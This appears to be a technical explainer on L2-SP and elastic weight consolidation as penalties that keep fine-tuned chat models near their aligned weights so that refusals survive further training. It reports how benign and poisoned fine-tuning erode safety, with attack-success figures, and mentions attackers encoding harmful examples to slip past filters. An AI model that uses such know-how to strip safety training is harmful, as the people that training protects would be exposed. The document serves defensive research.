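# Elastic weight consolidation and L2-SP for preserving aligned behavior in fine-tuned language models

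## Why pull a fine-tuned model back toward its aligned weights?

L2-SP and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) train a neural network on something new while keeping it close to the original network. Each adds a penalty to the training objective that grows as the network's weights, its internal numbers, move away from a saved copy. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced EWC for networks that learned digit-recognition tasks and Atari games one after another. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) recommended L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", for adapting image classifiers. The methods have since become relevant to AI safety because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and further training on other material, sometimes quite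 innocent material, can undo that work.

### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The result depends on the weights, of which a chat model has billions. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. For a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$, the usual loss is

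$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A model that gives the right next token a probability of 0.9 pays about 0.1 for it. At a probability of 0.01 it pays about 4.6.

The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. A training step computes the gradient on a few examples and moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from a model that already works, usually with far less data than the original training used.

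Most chat models have been fine-tuned at least once before anyone downloads them. After training a model on a huge body of general text, developers fine-tune it on sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) or on pairs of better and worse answers (as in direct preference optimization). The aligned checkpoint is the set of weights they save at the end, when the model is helpful and refuses harmful requests. To build one for *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 prompts. Half were harmful and came with detailed refusals, while the other half only looked harmful because of a keyword or a touchy subject. Preserving such a model's behavior therefore means keeping both its refusals and its willingness to answer everything else.

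An aligned model may then be fine-tuned for a particular job. A hospital might train it on medical questions, or a customer might upload examples to a company that fine-tunes the model and hosts the result, which Alssum and colleagues call fine-tuning as a service. This second round of training starts from the aligned weights, but ordinary fine-tuning does very little to keep the model close to them.

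### How harmless data weakens refusals

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of an old skill while a network learns a new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed it with handwritten digits. They made several versions of the same recognition task, each with its own fixed shuffle of the pixels in every image, and trained one network on the versions in turn. Under plain training, performance on the first version fell steeply once training on the second began, and kept falling as training continued. They explained that weights that mattered for the old task had changed to suit the new one. Mixing the data of both tasks prevents this because every update is then based on both.

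Alssum and colleagues apply the idea to safety by treating alignment as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. Suppose the data consists of math word problems. Every gradient then comes from predicting the next token in a solution to a math problem. Some of the weights involved also help the model refuse when a user wants instructions for a weapon, and training will change them if that lowers the loss on math. The loss doesn't measure the damage to refusals, because the data contains no requests for weapons and the loss has no term for the old behavior. Refusals may still survive, but only if training on math happens not to change the weights they depend on.

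Li and colleagues made a similar complaint about fine-tuning image classifiers. They wrote that, apart from starting at the old weights and stopping early, fine-tuning has no mechanism for retaining what the network learned before. Weight decay, the standard penalty at the time, works against retention because it pulls every weight toward zero and so away from its trained value.

Fine-tuning can make an aligned chat model less safe even when the user doesn't intend it to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the early warning that most later papers cite, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of several aligned models on just 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The share of harmful prompts that the models answered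 rose from at most 7% to between 60% and 86%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial safety losses in two models after training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, though the losses were smaller than after training on openly harmful data.

Researchers disagree about which harmless examples weaken a model's safety. One theory is that a few outliers do the damage because their gradients point the same way as those of harmful data. Guo and colleagues tested this by picking the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, using two different ranking methods. The trained models still answered more than half of the harmful prompts. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that examples with large gradients cause more harm than those with moderate ones. They trace many of the large gradients to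 a format mismatch, in which the aligned model tends to write at length but the data has a one-word answer. The two results are compatible. Careful selection reduces the damage but doesn't remove it, so a method that acts directly on the weights could still help.

A fine-tuned model that answers harmful requests may sometimes still recognize them as harmful, rather than having forgotten how. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring the harmful answers back to zero after the 100-example training, which would be odd if the model had lost that ability. They think the model still has it, but that recognizing a harmful request no longer leads to refusing it. If they are right, a penalty has to be designed with care, because a small change to the wrong weights could be enough to stop the refusals.

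### Poisoned data is a different problem

The fine-tuning data discussed so far has been harmless. Alssum and colleagues also study poisoned data, in which some examples pair a harmful request with an answer that complies. The poison ratio $p$ is the share of such examples in the fine-tuning set, which they set to 10% by default.

A model fine-tuned on harmless data can in principle learn the new task and stay safe, for example by solving equations while still refusing to help with a bomb. The only difficulty is that training doesn't optimize for both. Poisoned data creates a direct conflict, because lowering the loss on a harmful example requires making the harmful answer more probable. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, refusals and other safe answers must become less probable. On SST2, a task of labeling movie reviews as positive or negative, one model answered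 6.2% of harmful prompts after plain fine-tuning on clean data and 78.3% when a tenth of the data was poisoned.

A penalty on the weights depends on how far they move, regardless of whether a movie review or a harmful answer caused the movement. A penalty strong enough to keep the model from learning harmful answers may well also keep it from learning some of the harmless material. Harmful examples can be filtered out beforehand, but Alssum and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers encoded them to get past the filters. Good results on harmless data are therefore weak evidence of how a penalty would perform against an attacker.

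### The penalized objective

The remedy that L2-SP and EWC share is to put the missing term back, in an indirect form. In place of the new task's loss alone, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda \, D(\theta, \theta^{*}).$$

Here $\theta^{*}$ is the anchor, the fixed weights toward which the penalty pulls. In the simplest case it is the aligned checkpoint. $D$ measures the distance between the current weights and the anchor, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary fine-tuning. As $\lambda$ grows, a given movement has to improve the new task more to outweigh the penalty, and at very large values the model hardly moves. L2-SP and EWC differ in $D$. L2-SP penalizes movement of every weight equally, while EWC penalizes it more for weights with higher estimated Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the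 model's output probabilities respond to small changes in a weight.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties the weights to the old solution. They expect that the model can still learn the new task because large networks have many more weights than they need. Many different settings therefore perform equally well, and one of the good settings for the new task probably lies close to the old one. This argument makes a nearby solution likely when the two tasks are compatible, but it gives no reason to expect one when the new data contains answers that the old training taught the model to refuse.

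The penalty measures how far the weights have moved, and the formula has no term for refusals. People use it in the hope that a model with nearly the same weights will behave in nearly the same way.

Penalizing changes to the weights preserves behavior only indirectly, but the person doing the update needs no safety examples. L2-SP requires only the starting weights. EWC requires examples of the old behavior once, to estimate how much each weight matters, and after that it uses the stored numbers instead. The main alternative is replay, which mixes saved examples of the old task into the new training. Storage is a weak reason to avoid replay if the goal is only to preserve refusals. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the store of examples has to grow with the number of tasks, but the replay methods that Alssum and colleagues tried used only 250 safety examples alongside 5,000 math problems.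 That text takes far less space than a second copy of a seven-billion-weight model, which is 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and EWC's importance numbers would take as much again at the same precision. A better argument for a penalty is that people who download an open model get its weights but often don't get the data that aligned it.

### LoRA

Much of the fine-tuning in this literature uses low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed as a way to train far fewer weights. LoRA freezes each chosen $d \times k$ weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $BA$, so that the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly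 as it did before, and after training the correction can be added into $W_0$ so that the model runs at its usual speed. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. LoRA also makes it easy to penalize distance from the starting weights, because those weights are already in memory and $BA$ is exactly the difference from them. Ordinary weight decay on $B$ and $A$ now pulls the model back toward where it started. However, LoRA restricts only the rank of the change, not its size. In the Alpaca experiments of Guo and colleagues, models trained with LoRA answered at most a quarter of the harmful prompts after 100 examples, but after 5,000 examples the worst of them answered 59%. Both Alssum and colleagues and Bach and colleagues tested EWC with LoRA, so any benefit they measured comes on top of whatever protection LoRA already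 gives.

### Measuring what survives

An experiment on these penalties has to check the old behavior and the new skill separately. The usual measures are these:

- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully, so lower is safer. A second language model usually acts as judge and labels each answer safe or unsafe.
- **Refusal rate** is the share of prompts in a given set that the model declines to answer. A high rate is good on harmful prompts and bad on harmless ones, so the number means nothing until one knows the set.
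- **Over-refusal** is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest and OR-Bench are collections of prompts made to provoke it.
- **Helpfulness** is how well the model serves ordinary requests. Few papers measure it directly, and most substitute tests of general knowledge, truthfulness or reasoning.
- **New-task accuracy** is performance on the job that the fine-tuning was for, for instance the share of unseen math problems that the model solves.

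ASR and the refusal rate on harmful prompts may not add up to 100%. A damaged model that replies to a bomb request with gibberish has neither refused nor given a harmful answer, but the reply counts as safe under ASR. ASR also depends on the prompts and the judge, so comparisons within a paper are much more reliable than comparisons between papers. Guo and colleagues used one prompt collection with GPT-4o mini as judge, while Alssum and colleagues averaged over three collections and used Llama-Guard-3-8B.

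A low ASR alone is weak evidence that fine-tuning succeeded. A model that replies "I can't help with that" to every message would have a perfect ASR of 0% on 100 harmful prompts, but its over-refusal rate would be 100% on 100 harmless prompts that look suspicious, and it would solve none of 100 math problems. If the penalty is so strong that the weights never move, the model keeps the aligned checkpoint's exact ASR and over-refusal rate but learns nothing from fine-tuning.

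Real methods show a milder form of the same tradeoff. Alssum and colleagues compared two defenses after poisoned training on a coding task: Lisa, which keeps using safety examples during fine-tuning, and Learning without Forgetting, which keeps the model's internal activations close to those of the aligned checkpoint. Lisa had the lower attack success rate, 1.2% against 4.3%, but it refused 23.5% of the harmless prompts, compared with 2.1% for Learning without Forgetting.

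## What do L2-SP and EWC add to training?

In the penalized objective, the distance $D$ determines which changes to the aligned weights are expensive and which are nearly free.

### L2-SP

Li and colleagues use half the squared distance from the starting weights, so that training minimizes

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2 .$$

The sum runs over all the weights. The gradient for weight $i$ is

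$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial \theta_i} + \lambda(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*}).$$

The second term is zero when fine-tuning starts and grows in proportion to how far the weight has moved. A weight 0.02 from its anchor is pulled back twice as hard as a weight 0.01 away, whatever either one does in the model. Computing the term takes little extra work. For ResNet-101, an image classifier, it added less than 1% to the arithmetic of a training step.

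Weight decay is the same formula with zero in place of $\theta^{*}$. Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the aligned checkpoint and is now 0.52. L2-SP adds $0.02\lambda$ to its gradient, and weight decay adds $0.52\lambda$. If the loss on the new data doesn't depend on this weight, L2-SP returns it to 0.50, while weight decay shrinks it past 0.50 toward zero.

L2-SP can also be derived from a prior distribution over the weights. Under this prior, each weight's best value is normally distributed around its aligned value with variance $1/\lambda$, independently of the other weights. The log of the prior is the negative of the L2-SP penalty, plus a constant. The fine-tuning loss is the negative log probability of the new data, so minimizing the loss plus the penalty gives the most probable weights given the prior and the data. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, point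 out that the corresponding prior for weight decay has its mean at zero, which can be a harmful assumption about a model that already works. The L2-SP prior has a better center but is still crude, because it gives every weight the same standard deviation, whether or not refusals depend on that weight. If the loss is a sum over examples, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ gives a standard deviation of 0.01.

Li and colleagues also work out where training ends up in a simplified case. Suppose the new loss is quadratic along some direction, with curvature $h$ and its minimum at $a$. The penalized optimum along that direction is then

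$$\frac{h\,a + \lambda\,\theta^{*}}{h + \lambda},$$

a weighted average of the new task's optimum and the anchor. At $\lambda = 1$ and $h = 9$ the weights go 90% of the way to the new optimum, and at $h = 0.1$ they go 9% of the way. L2-SP therefore suppresses the movements that would have gained the new task little. Movements that lower the new loss steeply still go ahead, including any that damage refusals.

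The early evidence for L2-SP is mostly about accuracy on the new task. On a set of dog photographs, Li and colleagues raised accuracy from 81.4% with weight decay to 85.1% with L2-SP. Dogs were well represented in the original training data, however, and the advantage shrank on less similar material. A different group, Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), tuned both penalties equally in *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*. L2-SP's error was 2.9 points lower on dogs, only 0.2 to 0.5 points lower on birds, cars and flowers, and slightly higher on aircraft. Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, also found that L2-SP did worse on cars and aircraft, though it did better on a set of textures quite unlike the original data. Similarity therefore isn't the whole explanation, but a pull toward the old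 weights can clearly reduce accuracy when the new task needs different ones.

### Deriving EWC

EWC keeps the squared distances and multiplies each by an importance number:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2 .$$

$F_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix at the anchor. If every $F_i$ equals one, the EWC formula reduces to L2-SP. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the EWC formula in four steps, each of which needs an assumption.

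**The posterior.** Call the alignment data $\mathcal{D}_A$ and the new data $\mathcal{D}_B$. Assume that the loss on each is minus its log probability under the model, and that the two are independent once the weights are fixed. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A, \mathcal{D}_B) = \log p(\mathcal{D}_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A) + \text{const}.$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the new task's loss. The second is the posterior after the old task, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights given the alignment data. That data appears nowhere else in the equation, so it is no longer needed once the posterior is known. L2-SP in effect replaces the posterior with a Gaussian of the same width in every direction.

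**The Laplace approximation.** Nobody can write down the exact posterior of a large network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centered on its peak:

$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A) \approx \text{const} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^{*})^{\top} H\,(\theta-\theta^{*}).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the alignment loss at $\theta^{*}$ (ignoring a contribution from the prior from before alignment). There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. The approximation holds only if the aligned checkpoint is at or near a minimum of the alignment loss and the new weights stay close enough to it for a quadratic to describe that loss.

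**Fisher in place of the Hessian.** The Hessian is expensive to compute. Away from an exact minimum it can also have negative curvature, and then the penalty would reward moving away from the anchor. The Fisher information avoids both problems. In the notation of van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, its diagonal entries are

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^{*}}(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big|_{\theta=\theta^{*}} \right)^{2} \right].$$

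The Fisher value for weight $i$ is estimated from prompts in the alignment data and answers sampled from the aligned model. The estimate is the average, over many prompts and answers, of the squared derivative of the answer's log probability with respect to that weight. Most implementations take shortcuts in this calculation, which needs only first derivatives and can't produce a negative number. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that the Fisher matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum. More exactly, the two agree when the answers in the alignment data have the same distribution as the model's own answers.

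The full Fisher matrix for a model with seven billion weights has about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. EWC keeps only the seven billion on the diagonal, so it treats the effect of changing one weight as independent of changes to the others.

Taken literally, the derivation determines the penalty strength $\lambda$. $F_i$ is an average over examples, whereas the alignment loss is a sum over them, so the curvature of that loss is $N_A$ times $F_i$, where $N_A$ is the number of alignment examples. If fine-tuning averages its loss over $N_B$ new examples, the matching value is $\lambda = N_A/N_B$. With 10,000 alignment prompts and 5,000 math problems, that gives $\lambda = 2$. In practice, researchers tune $\lambda$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose 400 by search in their Atari experiments. Tuning makes up for some of the errors in the approximations, but the penalty no longer matches the posterior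 that the derivation started from.

### Is the aligned checkpoint near a minimum?

The Laplace step is the hardest to justify for a chat model because it assumes the loss has no slope at the starting weights. Developers often stop supervised fine-tuning after a few passes over the data, when the loss still has a slope. Suppose the slope for some weight is 0.1 and its $F_i$ is 1. Moving the weight 0.01 uphill adds 0.001 to the alignment loss through the slope and only 0.00005 through the curvature. EWC's penalty includes only the curvature term, although the slope term is twenty times larger.

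Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further. It trains the model to earn a higher reward, and the final weights need not minimize the loss on any dataset. The Fisher information then need not match the curvature of the objective that produced the refusals. Direct preference optimization does use a dataset, but its loss compares the probabilities of a better and a worse answer, so the curvature of that loss is not the Fisher information either. These points follow from the derivation of EWC, not from experiments, and EWC could still work where the derivation fails. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained their Atari agents by reinforcement learning, and EWC let one network learn several games, though it scored lower than ten separate networks.

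Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the Fisher estimates by adding random noise to the weights of an agent that had learned a single game. Noise that was larger on weights with low Fisher information did less damage than noise of equal size on all weights, which supports using $F_i$ as a measure of importance. But noise restricted to directions that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher estimate, did as much damage as the first kind of noise. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant, and EWC barely constrains those weights.

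### EWC as a limit on changes to the outputs

A second justification for EWC doesn't require the checkpoint to be a minimum of anything. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt $x$, the divergence between the aligned model's answers and the fine-tuned model's answers is

$$\mathrm{KL}(x) = \sum_y p_{\theta^{*}}(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta^{*}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta}(y \mid x)} .$$

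Write $\delta = \theta - \theta^{*}$ for the change in the weights and expand in powers of $\delta$. The constant term is zero because the two distributions coincide at $\delta = 0$. The first-order term is

$$-\delta^{\top}\sum_y p_{\theta^{*}}(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log p_{\theta^{*}}(y \mid x) = -\delta^{\top}\,\nabla \sum_y p_{\theta^{*}}(y \mid x) = 0,$$

since the probabilities always add up to one. The second-order term contains the average of $-\nabla^2 \log p$ over the model's own answers, and differentiating the same identity once more shows that this average is the Fisher matrix. Averaged over prompts, the result is

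$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2 ,$$

where the last step keeps only the diagonal. The EWC penalty is therefore roughly $\lambda$ times the change in the model's outputs.

The first-order term vanishes at any setting of the weights, so this interpretation also holds for models trained with reinforcement learning. It requires the true Fisher, computed with the model's own outputs. It also justifies less, because it covers only prompts like those used to estimate the Fisher, and it preserves the aligned model's mistakes on those prompts as well as its refusals.

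The formula is also accurate only for small changes. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and refuses a request with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At a refusal probability of 0.9, the Fisher information is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Lowering the weight by 0.5 reduces the probability to about 0.85, and the formula gives a divergence of 0.011, close to the exact value of 0.013. Lowering the weight by 4 instead reduces the probability to 0.14, and the formula gives 0.72, about half the exact value of 1.45.

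Developers already use a KL penalty when they align models. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović describe the standard objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from a reference model. Measuring that divergence directly requires computing the reference model's probabilities throughout training, while EWC requires estimating the Fisher information only once. EWC therefore approximates the penalty with less computation, but the approximation becomes less accurate as the weights move away from the anchor. The standard objective takes the divergence in the opposite direction from the one EWC approximates, but the two directions agree to second order.

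### The penalty step and when it becomes unstable

In Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, EWC appears as two separate updates. The first is an ordinary step on the new task with learning rate $\eta$, which gives an intermediate value $\theta_i'$. The second is a gradient step on the penalty alone:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i' - \eta\lambda F_i(\theta_i' - \theta_i^{*}) = (1-c_i)\,\theta_i' + c_i\,\theta_i^{*}, \qquad c_i = \eta\lambda F_i .$$

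The second update moves the weight a fraction $c_i$ of the way back to its anchor. For L2-SP the fraction is $\eta\lambda$ for every weight. Each penalty step multiplies the distance from the anchor by $1 - c_i$, so it is easy to follow what happens to a weight that starts at a distance of 1 and has no gradient from the new task:

| $c_i$ | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
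| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 | −3.38 |

When $c_i$ is at most 1, the step interpolates between the current weight and the anchor. Between 1 and 2, the step overshoots the anchor but still leaves the weight closer to it than before. Above 2, the distance grows with every step and training diverges.

This is a bigger problem for EWC than for L2-SP, because the weight with the largest $F_i$ sets the limit for all of them. Suppose the learning rate is $10^{-5}$, the largest $F_i$ is 1,000 and a typical one is 0.001. Keeping every $c_i$ at or below 1 requires $\lambda \le 100$. At $\lambda = 100$, the penalty closes only a millionth of the gap for a typical weight at each step, or about 0.1% over a thousand steps. One remedy is to cap $c_i$ at 1. Another is to replace $c_i$ with $c_i/(1+c_i)$, which stays below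 1. The replacement is well justified because it gives the exact minimum of $\tfrac12(\theta_i-\theta_i')^2 + \tfrac{c_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$, where the first term penalizes moving away from the point that the task step reached. Kleiman and colleagues prove the equivalent result for an average that uses one fraction for all weights.

Most code adds the penalty to the loss and takes one combined step instead of a separate penalty step. The combined step computes the pull before the weight has moved, so it doesn't shrink the latest task update as a separate step would. The two results differ by $\eta^2\lambda F_i$ times the new task's gradient, which is negligible when $c_i$ is small. In a combined step, the curvature of the new loss adds to that of the penalty, so the instability can set in earlier.

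Kleiman and colleagues propose interpolating between the model and its anchor only a few times per task, rather than at every step, using the same fraction for every weight. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on math and then on law. Raising the anchor's cumulative share from 0.25 to 0.75 increased math accuracy from 69.93% to 73.04% and lowered law accuracy from 91.22% to 88.05%. They measured math skill, not refusals, but the tradeoff is what one would expect from the penalty step.

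### What Adam does to the penalty

Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that weight's recent gradient sizes. When the penalty is added to the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient in the same way. If recent gradients are around 0.1 for one weight and 0.001 for another, the second weight is pulled a hundred times more strongly at the same distance from its anchor. L2-SP's pull is then no longer uniform, and it is weakest on the weights with the largest gradients. With EWC, the division can cancel part of the emphasis that the Fisher information is meant to provide.

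Adam also limits the effect of a larger $\lambda$. Once the penalty dominates a weight's gradient, the numerator and denominator of Adam's update grow together, so the step stays at roughly the learning rate. This prevents the runaway growth in the last row of the table, but it also means a higher $\lambda$ no longer brings the weight back faster.

*Recall and Learn* (2020) identified the uneven pull in language-model fine-tuning and proposed RecAdam, which applies the penalty outside Adam's division. It extended earlier work by Loshchilov and Hutter, who had made the same change to weight decay. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović give a simple version for L2-SP, in which each iteration first moves the weights by

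$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\lambda(\theta-\theta^{*})$$

and then makes the ordinary optimizer update. Putting $F_i$ into the first step gives decoupled EWC. The pull is again proportional to $F_i$, but the limit on $\eta\lambda F_i$ also returns.

In theory, decoupling the penalty generally leads to a different solution from that of the stated objective, because the pull is balanced against Adam's rescaled gradient. If training with the coupled penalty converges, the total gradient is zero at that point, so it still finds a solution of the stated objective. Fine-tuning rarely runs long enough to converge, so the strength of the pull during training probably matters more.

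A decoupled penalty can also be much weaker than its coefficient suggests. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović used a strength of 0.5 while aligning a model with 551 million weights, with a peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ over 23,040 steps. Even if the learning rate had stayed at its peak, the penalty would have closed only about 3.4% of a gap that existed from the start between the weights and the values it pulls them toward. Closing half of that gap would have taken a strength of about 10. Their ablations vary the reward head and the underlying model but not the penalty, so they don't show whether such a weak penalty made any difference.

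### Penalties on LoRA adapters

With LoRA, the change to a weight matrix is the product $BA$. L2-SP on the full weights would penalize the squared size of this product, while ordinary weight decay on the adapter penalizes the squared sizes of $B$ and $A$ separately. Weight decay can therefore penalize identical models differently, because many pairs of factors give the same product. For example, if both factors are single numbers, the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both change the weight by 1, but their squares add up to 2 and 4.25.

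Even when the factors are balanced, the penalty on them grows linearly with the size of the change, while the L2-SP penalty grows quadratically. For single numbers, $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ is never less than $|ab|$, so the penalty on a change of size $s$ is at least $s$, compared with $s^2/2$ under L2-SP. With balanced factors, the penalty on a change of 0.01 is 0.01 instead of 0.00005, and the penalty on a change of 3 is 3 instead of 4.5. Penalizing the factors therefore penalizes small changes more than L2-SP does, and large changes less. Penalizing the product directly also takes little computation, because the squared size of $BA$ equals the trace of $(B^{\top}B)(AA^{\top})$, and at rank 8 both of those matrices are only 8 by 8.

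Whether to penalize the factors or their product matters even more for EWC. If $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the gradients for the factors are $GA^{\top}$ for $B$ and $B^{\top}G$ for $A$. A new adapter starts with $B = 0$, so the gradient and Fisher information for $A$ are both zero. An EWC penalty computed at that point would not constrain $A$, and the Fisher values for $B$ would depend on $A$'s random initialization. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) proves that penalizing the factors separately generally differs from penalizing the full update. Its method, EWC-LoRA, trains the factors but penalizes their product, using Fisher values for the product.

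Weight decay on an adapter pulls the model toward the frozen weights $W_0$, so it helps preserve the alignment only if $W_0$ is the aligned checkpoint. This is true when the developer merged the alignment into $W_0$ and the user trains a fresh adapter. But some developers align a model with LoRA and keep the alignment in a separate adapter on an unaligned base. If the user continues training that adapter, $BA$ contains the alignment, and weight decay gradually removes it. With a decoupled decay coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 5,000 steps would shrink each factor by about 10%, and their product by about 18%, unless gradients from the new data opposed it. With a coefficient of 0.01, the product would shrink by only 2%.

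These figures come from arithmetic, not from an experiment on refusals. The danger is easy to avoid by merging the aligned adapter into the frozen weights and starting a new one. If the adapter has to stay separate, the penalty should measure the distance between $BA$ and $B^{*}A^{*}$, the product of the aligned factors, so that its minimum is at the aligned checkpoint rather than the base model.

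## When do the two penalties give different results?

L2-SP and EWC differ only in how they distribute the pull among the weights. How much this matters depends on both the new task and the Fisher information. A model with two weights can show both effects.

### A model with two weights

Measure each weight's position $\delta$ from its anchor, so that the anchor is at 0. Suppose the new task's loss for each weight is $\tfrac12 h(\delta-b)^2$, with curvature $h$ and its minimum at $b$. Setting the derivative of the loss plus the penalty to zero gives

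$$\delta_{\text{EWC}} = \frac{h\,b}{h+\lambda F}, \qquad \delta_{\text{L2-SP}} = \frac{h\,b}{h+c}.$$

Here $c$ is the strength of L2-SP, which needs its own letter because it doesn't have to equal EWC's $\lambda$.

Let $h = 1$ and $b = 1$ for both weights, and let the old task's Fisher information be 9.9 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Assume that the old task's loss rises by exactly $\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\delta_i^2$, which is only an approximation in a real network. The new task pulls both weights equally hard toward 1, but the old task is 99 times more sensitive to the first. Without a penalty, both weights reach 1, the new task's loss falls to 0, and the old task's loss rises by 5.

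EWC with $\lambda = 1$ moves the first weight to 0.092 and the second to 0.909. The new-task loss is then 0.417, and the old loss has risen by 0.083. L2-SP reaches the same new-task loss at $c \approx 1.82$, with both weights at 0.355, but it raises the old loss by 0.63, more than seven times as much. Keeping the old loss as low with L2-SP as with EWC would require $c \approx 6.8$, and the new-task loss would then be 0.76.

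In this example, no other penalty could give a lower loss than EWC on both tasks. EWC minimizes the new-task loss plus $\lambda$ times the rise in the old-task loss. If other weights made both losses lower, they would also make this sum lower, so the EWC solution would not be the minimum. This holds only if the Fisher values are correct, the losses are quadratic and the weights don't interact.

### When the Fisher estimate is wrong

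Suppose an error swaps the two Fisher values. EWC then constrains the unimportant weight and lets the important one move, so the weights end at 0.909 and 0.092. The new-task loss is still 0.417, but the old-task loss rises by 4.1. Ordinary fine-tuning would have raised it by 5 and learned the new task perfectly, so the penalty makes the model much worse at the new task while giving the old one very little protection. Although a good Fisher estimate works better than a uniform pull, using a bad one can be worse than using none.

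The same comparison at other strengths gives the following results. In each row, the three penalties reach the same new-task loss:

| EWC's $\lambda$ | New-task loss | Old-loss rise, EWC | Old-loss rise, L2-SP | Old-loss rise, EWC with swapped values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 4.15 | 4.38 | 4.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.124 | 1.30 | 2.10 | 4.87 |
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.63 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 0.615 | 0.013 | 0.23 | 1.24 |
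| 100 | 0.912 | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 0.041 |

Someone who doubts the importance estimates could blend them with their average. A blend of 20% original estimate and 80% average changes the two importance numbers to about 6 and 4. At a new-task loss of 0.417, the old loss then rises by 0.48 if the original estimates were right and by 0.81 if they were swapped, compared with 0.63 for L2-SP. Blending therefore gives up most of the possible improvement over L2-SP but greatly reduces the possible harm. Real estimates presumably fall between these two cases, so the useful amount of blending depends on how accurate they are.

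### When the choice hardly matters

EWC and L2-SP are identical when every weight has the same Fisher information $F$ and $\lambda F = c$. They also give similar results at extreme strengths, because a very weak penalty leaves the weights near the new task's optimum and a very strong one keeps them near the anchor, however the penalty is distributed across them. In the table, the absolute gap between EWC and L2-SP is largest at $\lambda = 0.1$ and almost disappears at 100. The ratio between them is largest at the strong end, but both methods do almost no harm to the old task there.

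The two penalties can give the same trade-off between old and new loss even when the Fisher values are very uneven. Suppose the new task requires moving only the first weight, so that $b = 0$ for the second. The second weight then stays at its anchor under either penalty. Each value of the new-task loss corresponds to one position of the first weight, and so to one rise in the old loss. Tuning $\lambda$ or $c$ moves the first weight through the same positions, so EWC has no advantage. The same is true if only the second weight has to move.

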